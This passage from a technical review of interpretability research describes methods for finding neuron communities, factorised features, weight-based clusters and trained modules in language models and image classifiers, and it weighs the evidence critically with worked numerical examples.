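where h is the neuron's value on the last token and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. Like ADAG's score, this multiplies a neuron's value by how quickly the prediction responds to it. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. As a check, they averaged the scores over arithmetic prompts and took the top 40 neurons in layer 18. These included 17 of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found for addition, and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

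Next, Shilov and colleagues counted how many prompts each pair of neurons shared. Neurons that appear often will share many prompts by chance, so they converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected from the two neurons' frequencies. For example, if two neurons appear in 100,000 and 200,000 of a million prompts, they should share about 20,000 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 120, so 20,100 shared prompts give a z-score of only 0.8. Two neurons that appear in 1,000 and 2,000 prompts should share about two, so 20 shared prompts give a z-score of about 13. The researchers linked pairs with at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8, and weighted each link by its z-score.

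The Leiden algorithm then searched for the partition with the highest value of

Σ (link weight inside the group − γ × number of pairs in the group)

A larger γ gives smaller groups. Take two groups of three neurons, where the nine links between the groups have an average weight of 50. Merging the groups adds 450 to the first term and 9γ to the second. Merging is worthwhile at γ = 32, where the second term grows by 288, but not at γ = 64, where it grows by 576. Different behaviours may need groups of different sizes, so Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six values of γ and pooled the results. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the highest-scoring neurons on more than 20% of prompts.

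### Necessity and sufficiency

Each community then had to pass three tests on new prompts. Each test set neurons to zero on the last token and measured how much the prediction changed, in KL divergence.

- **Necessity:** removing the community must move the prediction by at least 0.7.
- **Layer necessity:** removing every MLP neuron in the same layers, apart from the always-on ones, must also move it by at least 0.7.
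- **Sufficiency:** removing every MLP neuron in those layers except the community and the always-on ones must move it by at most 0.2.

The sufficiency test means little unless the layer is necessary for the prediction, because if a layer has no influence, any group of its neurons is "sufficient", even an empty one. Shilov and colleagues also repeated the tests on subsets of each community's layers, because a community might explain the contribution of some layers and not others.

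A prompt counts as explained if any community passes all three tests on any of these subsets. With thousands of communities to try, some will pass by luck. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues built a random baseline by swapping neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the size of every community, its layers and how often each neuron appeared. In a separate experiment on one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. The grouping matters, but the shuffled communities still explained nearly a third as many prompts as the real ones. One likely reason is that some neurons matter so much that almost any community containing them passes the tests.

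### What the communities do

These four communities passed the tests on a range of prompts. The predictions come from one example of each.

| Function | Neurons | Layers | Prediction | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | are | is |
| Copy a name from earlier in the text | 7 | 4 | Delta | location |
| Addition | 8 | 2 | three | four |
| Multiplication | 42 | 4 | 47 | 43 |

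In the addition example, the text mentions 43 cases, 40 of them at the border, and the model has to supply the number of remaining cases. In the multiplication example, it has to complete 799 = 17 × 47. Both wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the rest of the model may still provide a rough estimate.

Ablating neurons one at a time would have missed the six neurons for "an", because they compensate for one another. In the copying community, removing one particular neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the same method could have found that neuron, but not the other six that work with it.

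A language model sorted the communities into classes. It classified 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and another 20% as mostly suppressing particular words, so arithmetic and copying are not typical of the collection. Grammar accounted for only 3% of communities but 15% of the prompts that the classified communities explained, because the same few rules apply often. Retrieval and computation together accounted for 4% of communities and 3% of those prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

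### The other nine tenths

A community explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of held-out prompts, but even there the explanation was partial, because the untested layers and all the attention layers kept working normally. The share of prompts falls to 8.7% if one community has to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it has to explain at least twelve.

Some of the remaining prompts may depend on computation spread over too many neurons for the search to find. Raising the size limit from 16 to 128 neurons increased coverage only from 6.7% to 10.3%, so raising it slightly further would probably not add much. But the search recorded only five neurons per layer for each prompt, so it could hardly have found a computation that uses hundreds of neurons in one layer.

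Other computations may be sparse but spread over several tokens. To complete "2+5=", some neurons might detect the numbers on the earlier tokens and others add them on the last one. The method examines only the last token, so it would miss the first group. Layers can also compensate for one another. If removing all the MLP neurons in a few layers barely changes a prediction, no community confined to those layers can pass the ablation test, however well it describes what they do.

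The method's weaknesses also explain part of the gap. In the smaller experiment, ranking neurons by activation alone cut coverage from 9.9% to 2.7%, so a better ranking score might raise coverage. The method also assigns each neuron to only one community at each value of γ, although neurons probably take part in several mechanisms. The choice of γ seems a less serious problem. The best single value covered 5.7% of prompts and the six values together covered 10.3%, but adding eight more raised the total only to 10.4%.

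For these reasons, the 10.3% doesn't measure how much of Llama's computation is sparse. Shilov and colleagues say it is not an upper limit, and the shuffled baseline is a reason not to treat all of it as evidence for the particular groups.

### Factorising the activations of an MLP layer

Communities are lists of neurons, and within one partition they can't overlap. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used a method that gives each neuron a weight in every group and allows it to belong to several. They collected the activations of one MLP layer in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looked for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

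A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a combination of neurons. Each column of Y lists how much of each feature one token contains. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) because only the entries of Y have to be nonnegative.

A layer with three neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose their values on three tokens are (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, −2) and (2, 2, −1). Two features reproduce all of them:

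- feature 1 is (2, 1, 0), which combines the first two neurons
- feature 2 is (0, 1, −1), which combines the last two with opposite signs

The first token contains feature 1 once, the second contains feature 2 twice, and the third contains each once. The second neuron is active on every token, so its top examples would look like a mixture of unrelated tokens. The factorisation accounts for this by including the neuron in both features.

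The rule against negative amounts excludes some alternatives, but not all of them. The sum and difference of the two features, (2, 2, −1) and (2, 0, 1), would reproduce the table only if the second token had −1 of the difference, which the rule forbids. But replacing feature 1 with (2, 0, 1) and keeping feature 2 reproduces the table without negative amounts. The three tokens then have amounts of (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), and the second neuron belongs only to feature 2.

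Shafran and colleagues find the two tables by repeatedly updating one while holding the other fixed. With Y fixed, they find Z by ordinary least squares. With Z fixed, they multiply each entry of Y by a nonnegative factor, so no entry changes sign. After each step, they keep only the largest 1% of the weights in each feature, which is about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared three ways of choosing the starting values and got similar scores in their tests. The small example shows how the three could still have produced different groups of neurons.

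### Steering with combinations of neurons

To label a feature, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the tokens with the largest amounts in the feature's row of Y. For later layers, they instead gave it the words the feature promotes or suppresses. They then amplified the feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that", trying seven strengths and both signs. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for the labelled concept and for fluency, and the researchers kept the best result for each feature.

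SNMF scored higher than publicly available SAEs in every layer tested in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It also often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that takes the average activation on 72 sentences expressing a concept and subtracts the average on 72 neutral ones. SNMF's scores were still low. In Llama, its combined score for concept and fluency averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer.

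The comparison also favoured SNMF because it was trained on 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 concepts, so its features were likely to match concepts that are easy to describe. The SAE latents were a random sample from large dictionaries trained on general text. SNMF also outperformed SAEs with 100 latents that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences, but they found such small SAEs hard to train, and the latents were active either too often or never. None of the baselines steered with single neurons, so the test doesn't measure how much better a combination of neurons works than its strongest neuron alone.

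### Shared and exclusive neurons for weekdays

Shafran and colleagues addressed that question more directly with features for the seven days of the week. The features shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's score, by between 0.5 (Tuesday) and 4.5 (Thursday), and lowered the scores of most other days.

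This describes the weekday features in more detail than the circle does, because it identifies which neurons represent "a weekday" in general and which distinguish one day from another. It only partly reflects the order of the days. Amplifying Thursday's exclusive neurons also slightly raised Wednesday, and amplifying Friday's lowered Thursday and Saturday less than the other days, but the neurons for Tuesday and Wednesday showed no such pattern. Because the experiment amplified the neurons instead of removing them, it shows how they can affect the output but not how much the model depends on them.

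Repeatedly factorising the features into fewer groups merged specific features into general ones, such as single days into "day of week". Shafran and colleagues conclude that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect how the model combines neurons rather than being a by-product of training. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues instead that dictionary learning itself causes the splitting. The merging alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because any method that describes 400 features with 50 must merge some of them.

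The better evidence for the hierarchy comes from interventions. In Llama, general features promoted 46% of the words that their specific versions promoted, compared with 5% for randomly chosen features. The hierarchy therefore partly reflects how the neurons affect the output, although more than half of the specific features' effects are missing from the general ones.

### Dividing a whole model into modules

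The groups so far contain at most a few hundred neurons. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigned every MLP neuron in three Qwen2.5 models to one of 5 to 20 modules. With ten modules, each contains tens of thousands of neurons. The method sorts neurons and text samples at the same time, so that each module pairs a set of neurons with the samples that activate it most.

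They first averaged each neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of a sample. They then rescaled these averages so that every neuron had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all samples. The objective is a product:

(mean activation inside modules) × (balance of module sizes)

The size of a module is its number of neurons times its number of samples, and the balance is the harmonic mean of these sizes. With 100 neurons and 100 samples, two equal modules each have a size of 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the balance is also 2,500. If one module has 99 of each and the other has one of each, the sizes are 9,801 and 1, and the balance drops to about 2. Without the balance factor, the best partition might consist of one huge module and several tiny ones.

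The search starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest objective, does the same for each sample, and repeats both steps until no neuron or sample moves. Yu and colleagues ran it on 7,000 samples from seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing.

Increasing the number of modules from 10 to 20 in the 3-billion-parameter model divided broad functions into narrower ones. "Algorithmic Programming" was replaced by several modules, including one for code analysis and debugging and one for software and system programming. "Writing" became creative, formal and professional writing. To test how informative the modules were, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a sample's category from each module's average activation. Its accuracy was 74% with 10 modules, 82% with 15 and 81% with 20, so the increase from 15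 to 20 added detail without helping to identify the categories. The best ordinary clustering method reached 73% with 10 modules and 79% with 20.

The modules are "decoupled" partly because the method assigns each neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron contributes to several functions. The method also rescales each neuron's values to average zero, so a neuron that is above average on its own module's samples must be below average on the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, the mean activation inside modules was 0.70. If the modules have equal numbers of samples, the mean outside them must be about −0.08. The clear contrast that Yu and colleagues show between matching and non-matching samples is therefore weak evidence that the functions are separate.

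A language model wrote the labels by summarising the samples with the highest activation in each module. Removing a functional module for programming should impair code more than prose, but Yu and colleagues did not test the labels by ablation. Some labels may reflect the form of a prompt more than a function. For example, in one division into five modules, a module responded mainly to short, direct queries. A comparison with random groups of neurons of the same size would also have helped, because averages over random groups might predict the categories fairly well too.

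This approach gives an overview of the whole model but less detail than single-neuron analysis. It can show that neurons for information retrieval are concentrated in the first layers and those for programming in much later ones. But it can't separate the choice between "is" and "are" from the rest of English grammar, whereas a community of nine neurons does.

### Linking skills to weight matrices

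Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, a related model, in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They used "module" to mean a single weight matrix, such as the one that computes attention queries in a given layer. They included a size-matched random control.

Their network connects skills to matrices through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT listed the skills, such as planning or working memory, that each question requires. For every dataset, the researchers then pruned the model, removing the weights that mattered least for its questions. They scored each matrix by

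(1 − change in accuracy) × (share of the matrix's weights that survive)

Suppose pruning lowers accuracy by 0.1 and leaves 90% of a matrix's weights. The matrix scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 80 questions in the dataset require reasoning, the dataset adds 80 × 0.81 = 64.8 to the link between that matrix and reasoning. Adding up all the datasets gives the links between skills and matrices. Two matrices have a strong link if they matter for the same skills, and two skills have a strong link if they rely on the same matrices. (The next section covers methods that use the connection weights directly.)

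Bhandari and colleagues divided both networks with Louvain clustering, which looks for groups whose members are more strongly linked to each other than chance predicts. They compared the groups of skills with categories from cognitive science, such as memory, executive function and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between roughly −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and level of pruning. Skills that psychologists group together therefore did not noticeably rely on the same matrices.

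The groups of matrices had significantly different mixtures of skills. However, the links between matrices came from their skills, so clustering the matrices by those links should produce such differences even if the groups have no separate functions.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the groups' function by training the models further on questions matched to a group's skills. They updated that group of matrices, a random selection of the same size, or all the matrices. Updating the matching group changed the weights the most, but accuracy was not clearly better than with the random selection. Updating all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

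They conclude that the models differ from the human brain, where learning a skill mainly changes the regions responsible for it. They see a closer resemblance to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they describe as having specialised parts but depending heavily on interaction between those parts. They base this analogy on published descriptions of brains, and did not measure brain activity or compare it with the models.

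The fine-tuning result is good evidence against using these groups to decide which matrices to train, but it doesn't rule out specialisation on a smaller scale. The six neurons for "an" are in six different layers, so an analysis of whole matrices would make their function look widely distributed, even though those six neurons are enough for it. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn something new, which may not be where it stores the skills it already has.

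## Clusters in the weights of trained networks

Most of the groups described so far depend on which inputs a researcher runs through the network. If training produces structural modules, they should be visible in the weights alone.

### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned image classifiers into graphs to test whether their weights form clusters. Each neuron is a node, and the link between two neurons in adjacent layers is as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, each node is a channel, the output of one filter over the whole image. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups, and the normalised cut measures how much link weight crosses between them.

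A low cut doesn't show that training arranged the weights into groups, because a few strong weights among many weak ones can form clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, which changes only their positions, and clustered the result. Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d through two weights of 1 and two of 0.1. If the strong weights are a–c and b–d, the best division has a cut of 0.18. If shuffling puts both strong weights on a's connections, the best division has a cut of 1.05 and only separates b from the other three neurons.

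An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training, the researchers pruned each network by removing the smallest weights until 90% were gone. The algorithm then divided the network into four groups, and the researchers compared the network's cut with those of 320 shuffled copies. They trained ten networks in each condition, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Half the conditions used dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training.

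| Dataset | Dropout | Networks with a lower cut than all their shuffles | Mean cut, trained | Mean cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Digits | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Clothing | no | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Clothing | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| Photographs | no | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Photographs | yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Most of the networks were more clusterable than chance, but the differences were small. Dividing the cut by four gives the average probability that a random walk leaves its group at the next step. For digits without dropout, this probability is 50% in the trained networks and 51% in the shuffled ones. In the clearest case, clothing with dropout, it is 43% against 50%. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Without dropout, five of the ten networks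 trained on photographs were less clusterable than any of their shuffles.

The 2021 experiments used 12 groups and more kinds of network. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were all more clusterable than nearly all of 100 shuffles. Medium-sized convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were usually not that clusterable unless training had included both dropout and pruning. All these networks classify images. A language model would need a different graph, because its residual stream lets a neuron influence every later layer, not just the next one.

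### Where the clusters come from

Pruning might produce clusters by itself, whatever the network has learned. The 2020 paper tested this by training networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks trained on 60,000 such images learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Networks trained on only 3,000 images without dropout memorised every label. All ten of these were more clusterable than all their shuffles, with a mean cut of 1.88 against 2.01 for the shuffles.

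Clusters therefore seem to accompany learning. But 1.88 is also the mean cut for networks trained on clothing without dropout, and random labels have no natural sub-tasks for the clusters to perform. So a cluster in the weights is poor evidence of a meaningful function, even if it is too strong to be due to chance.

Filan and colleagues also tried to encourage clusters through the task. They placed two digits side by side and trained a network to give the last digit of their sum. Some neurons could then process the left digit and others the right. In a comparison task, the two images showed the same digit, which was also the answer. The cuts of networks trained on the sum differed more from those of their shuffled versions, as predicted, but were not lower in absolute terms.

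A more direct way to get clusters is to add a penalty to the training loss. The values μ in the spectral clustering equation fall as a graph becomes easier to divide, so Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth smallest of them. Networks trained this way were more clusterable and lost little accuracy. These values take a lot of computation for large networks, so the test used networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and images of digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

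Another method takes less computation because it changes only the starting weights. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of c tags, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by β, and multiplies the weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With four tags and β = 0.8, the factors are 0.8 and 1.6, which leaves the average weight strength unchanged. This method also made networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but neither result shows that the clusters perform different functions.

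### Removing a cluster

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what the clusters do by removing them. They split each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They counted a piece as important if removing it lowered accuracy more than removing the random groups did. To see whether a piece mattered more for some classes than others, they measured the drop in accuracy for each class and took the difference between the largest and smallest drops.

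They also used gradient descent to design an image that excited all the neurons in a piece as strongly as possible. If one image can excite them all, the neurons probably respond to related visual features.

For each measurement, they compared a piece's value x with the average μ for its random groups:

effect = average of 2x / (x + μ)

An effect of 1 means that the typical piece is no different from a random group. These are the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network:

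| Network and data | Importance | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

In three of the five networks, removing a typical piece did less damage than removing random neurons, but Hod and colleagues still found more highly important pieces than chance would predict. They computed each piece's percentile among its random groups, where a low percentile means high importance, and averaged the negative logarithms of these percentiles. Random groups would give about 0.98. If half the pieces are at the 5th percentile and half at the 95th, the statistic rises to 1.52, even though the middle of the distribution is unchanged. The statistic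 was 1.50 for the VGG network on CIFAR-10, where the typical piece was clearly less important than random neurons.

The typical piece was not specific to particular classes, and low importance does not fully explain this. In VGG-16, removing the typical piece did more damage than removing random neurons but affected the classes more evenly. The VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 had more pieces that were highly class-specific than chance would predict (a statistic of 2.12), although its typical piece was much less class-specific than random neurons.

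The evidence that neurons in a cluster respond to shared visual features is also weak for clusters found from weights. Clusters found from correlated activations scored up to 1.38 on CIFAR-10, but neurons that are usually active together should be easier to excite with one image. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups worth studying, but it doesn't identify what a group does.

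### Learning which weights a task needs

Clustering neurons may be the wrong way to find functions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare neurons to wires that several computations can share, and argue that the weights perform the computations. They therefore searched for functional modules made of weights, starting from a task instead of the network's graph.

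They first trained a network and froze its weights. They then gave each weight w a switch b, which either keeps the weight or removes it:

w′ = w · b, where b is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−l)) and 0 otherwise

Gradient descent adjusts l, the number that controls the switch, to minimise

error on the chosen task + α Σ l

The second term pushes every switch towards "off", so only the switches for weights the task needs should stay on. Each switch starts with a 90% probability of being on. At the end, a weight stays in the module if its switch's probability of being on is above 50%. Because a switch can't change a weight's size, the search can only use what the network has already learned.

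Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties. A modular network should use different weights for different functions, and reuse the same weights when it needs one function twice. To test for the first property, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that chose the operation. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the networks specialised to some degree.

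To test the second property, they trained networks to compute both a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs, but the operation was the same. One network was a simple feedforward network, and the other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that can process the sums one after the other. They found the weights each network needed for a + b, then tested the network with only those weights and with only the remaining ones.

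| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

With 100 possible answers, guessing would be correct 1% of the time. The networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. How much two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same operation.

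Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format. Its weights have to move and transform the information at once, and training doesn't favor separating these jobs. A network may therefore contain several copies of an addition module instead of one. This may not hold for every architecture, since the 28 addition neurons in Llama are used for several kinds of question.

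The lack of reuse also appeared in a simple language task, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained networks on every kind of command, then learned switches on a subset where "jump" appeared only by itself. Other commands in the subset still illustrated all the rules. The surviving weights should have handled "jump twice" if the network applied general rules, but accuracy on such combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the search had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP", so the network seems to have used separate weights for particular combinations.

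In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, some weights mattered mainly for one class. Removing those for aeroplanes made the network mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues clustered another CIFAR-10 network by its connections and found that some groups were unusually class-specific, but the typical group was not. A clustering algorithm could miss some of the weights that serve one class, because those weights need not be strongly connected to one another.

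### Causes and effects give different groups

Two neurons can also belong together either because they respond to the same inputs, which *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls upstream similarity, or because they affect the output in the same way, which it calls downstream similarity.

A layer of four neurons shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, and

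h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₁, h₃ = x₂, h₄ = x₂

y₁ = h₁ + h₃, y₂ = h₂ + h₄

Grouping the neurons by input puts h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, while grouping them by output puts h₁ with h₃ and h₂ with h₄. Each grouping is perfect by its own measure, but no two neurons are grouped together in both.

Lange and colleagues tested simple fully connected networks using four measures of similarity between neurons, each with and without rescaling. The two upstream measures were the covariance of two neurons' values and the similarity of their sensitivity to each input. One downstream measure compared the neurons' effects on the final layer, and the other measured how much the loss depended on both neurons jointly. For each measure, they chose the clusters with the highest modularity score, which is the similarity inside the clusters minus the similarity expected by chance.

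Two measures usually produced similar clusters if both were upstream or both were downstream, but upstream clusters had little in common with downstream ones. The disagreement in the four-neuron example therefore also occurs in trained networks. Dropout greatly increased modularity here too, although these clusters were based on similar function rather than on links in the weights.

Anyone who clusters neurons therefore has to choose which kind of similarity to use. Groups based on activations may describe how the network sorts its inputs without describing the parts that produce its outputs. ADAG, the method for grouping neurons in attribution graphs, avoids the choice by requiring both kinds of similarity to be high. It would find no groups in the four-neuron example, which is arguably correct.

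### Two modules with a controllable number of links

The experiments above search for modules in ordinary networks. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) instead built a network with two known structural modules and tested whether the two modules did different jobs.

Each of the two modules had 100 neurons, all connected to one another, and received its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd, both even or one of each. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

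There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible links from one module to the other. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p that existed from a single link in each direction to all of them. For two equal modules, the standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every link exists and 0.5 when none does. With 100 links in each direction, p is 0.01 and Q is 0.49.

They measured how far each module specialised in its own digit in three ways:

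- **Readout.** They passed each module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, then retrained only the connections after the bottleneck to name one of the digits. Without the bottleneck, even a module with random weights could do this well, because its activations still contained most of the image.
- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many were in each module.
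- **Correlation.** They held one digit fixed, changed the other, and measured how similar the module's activations remained.

Each measure gives a module one score for its own digit and one for the other. The specialisation is

(own − other) / (own + other)

If a module identifies its own digit with 90% accuracy and the other with 30%, its specialisation is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A value of 1 means complete specialisation, and 0 means that the module is equally accurate on both digits.

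The readout and correlation measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than 100 links in each direction. The weight masks showed some specialisation at lower Q, but little below about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which would count as strongly modular in most studies of networks, there was little or no specialisation by any measure.

The result is less surprising given the number of links between the modules. At Q = 0.35, each module still sends about 1,760 links to the other, though one bit of information would be enough. If the links can carry everything, nothing in training favors keeping the digits apart. Q is not very sensitive to the number of links, and cutting them from 1,000 to 100 raises it only from 0.41 to 0.49.

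The agreement between the measures matters because each has a weakness. For example, searching for a mask can produce a working sub-network even when all the weights are random. Béna and Goodman checked that masks worked much better on trained networks. The same concern applies to the masks of Csordás and colleagues, but their test of the remaining weights adds evidence that the two sums were separate.

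The later version of the study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used modules of 25 neurons and replaced the weight masks with a form of ablation. Specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4. The modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since one digit then revealed much about the other. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if they were too small to recognise both digits on their own.

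If the same holds elsewhere, training does little to make a network with many spare neurons divide work among its parts. But this network has two small modules and was trained on one artificial task, so the result doesn't show how often structure and function coincide in large models.

Building parallel modules into the architecture doesn't guarantee specialisation either. Sun and Guyon cite a study of networks that combine the outputs of several parallel modules, as mixture-of-experts models do. Networks with well-specialised modules performed well, but ordinary training of the whole network was not enough to produce such modules.

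### Penalties on long connections

In most networks, a neuron's position within its layer has no meaning, because swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change the network's output. Neurons in a brain have physical positions, and longer connections take more material and energy. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjectured that this difference helps explain why brains are more modular. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position in space and penalises each weight in proportion to its size and the length of its connection. It also periodically swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens strong connections.

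On simple tasks, such as computing a mathematical formula, the resulting networks had modules visible in a diagram. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether this modularity helps other methods of interpretation, using a network that classifies handwritten digits.

Nainani looked for circuits that detect circles or straight lines. For circles, Nainani ran the network on a 3, replaced one neuron's value with its value from a run on an 8, and measured how far the output moved towards the output for an 8. The neurons with the largest effects in each layer formed the circuit. The comparison included an ordinary network and one trained with a lasso penalty, which shrinks weights without regard to distance. The output gap in the table is the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's,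 so lower is better.

| | Modular training | Lasso penalty only | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output gap, circles | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 8.94 ± 1.98 |
| Output gap, straight lines | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 7.12 ± 1.59 |
| Sparsity of circuit, circles | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.864 |
| Search time, circles | 93.8 s | 94.3 s | 95.4 s |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary network came from the lasso penalty alone. Modular training improved the circle circuit further, but for straight lines the difference was well within the margin of error. Modular training also made the search less than 2% faster for either task, and it needed almost one and a half times as much memory, mainly because of the swaps. The circuits were sparser, but so were the full networks they came from. Nainani presents the results as a strong case for modular training, which seems too strong a conclusion to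 draw from one small network and two tasks.

### Modules in networks that choose actions

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, obtained clearer functional modules with a similar method. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned through rewards (reinforcement learning) to steer an agent through small grids. The agent had to avoid moving obstacles in one task, avoid them in three dimensions in another, and reach the correct one of two keys in the last.

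Their penalty grows with the logarithm of a weight's size times its distance:

λ Σ log(distance · |w| + 1)

Because of the logarithm, the penalty is lower for one strong connection than for two weaker ones with the same total weight. At distance 1, the penalty is 2 log 2 = 1.39 for two weights of 1 and log 3 = 1.10 for one weight of 2. The lasso penalty would be 2 in both cases. Soligo and colleagues also subtracted a constant from the distance, which sets how much length matters relative to weight. After the main training, they pruned the networks and trained them further without the penalty.

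The networks separated into modules for movement along different axes. To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues made one set of clusters from the weights and another from correlated activations. They then merged weight clusters when merging made them more isolated or brought them closer to the activation clusters. Because this method favors agreement between structure and activity, finding some agreement is not independent evidence that the two match.

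Interventions gave better evidence. Setting all of a module's parameters to −50 effectively switched it off. In the three-dimensional task, switching off one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, switching off another reduced up and down moves by 95%. In the obstacle tasks, the share of actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules could still make decisions. General damage would be unlikely to reduce movement along one axis so selectively. With a weaker penalty, the separation was less even. Switching off one module reduced its moves by 91%, but switching off the other reduced its moves by only 42%.

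When the modules first emerged, the average success rate was 11.4% lower in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% lower in the key task. Training took 17% longer, but the final networks had about 90% fewer parameters, or fewer still, so they take less compute to run. Movement in a grid divides naturally by axis, and few real tasks have parts that are so easy to separate.

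Researchers can also penalise shared function directly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks whose neurons belong to two fixed groups, with a penalty on the information that the groups share. The groups developed different functions before their connections separated, whereas methods based on connection length assume the opposite order. On a memory task with two independent channels, networks without the penalty mixed the channels. The experiments covered only simple tasks.

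### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed nearly all the connections, regardless of distance. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Because each neuron has only a few input and output connections, spreading a concept over many neurons becomes difficult.

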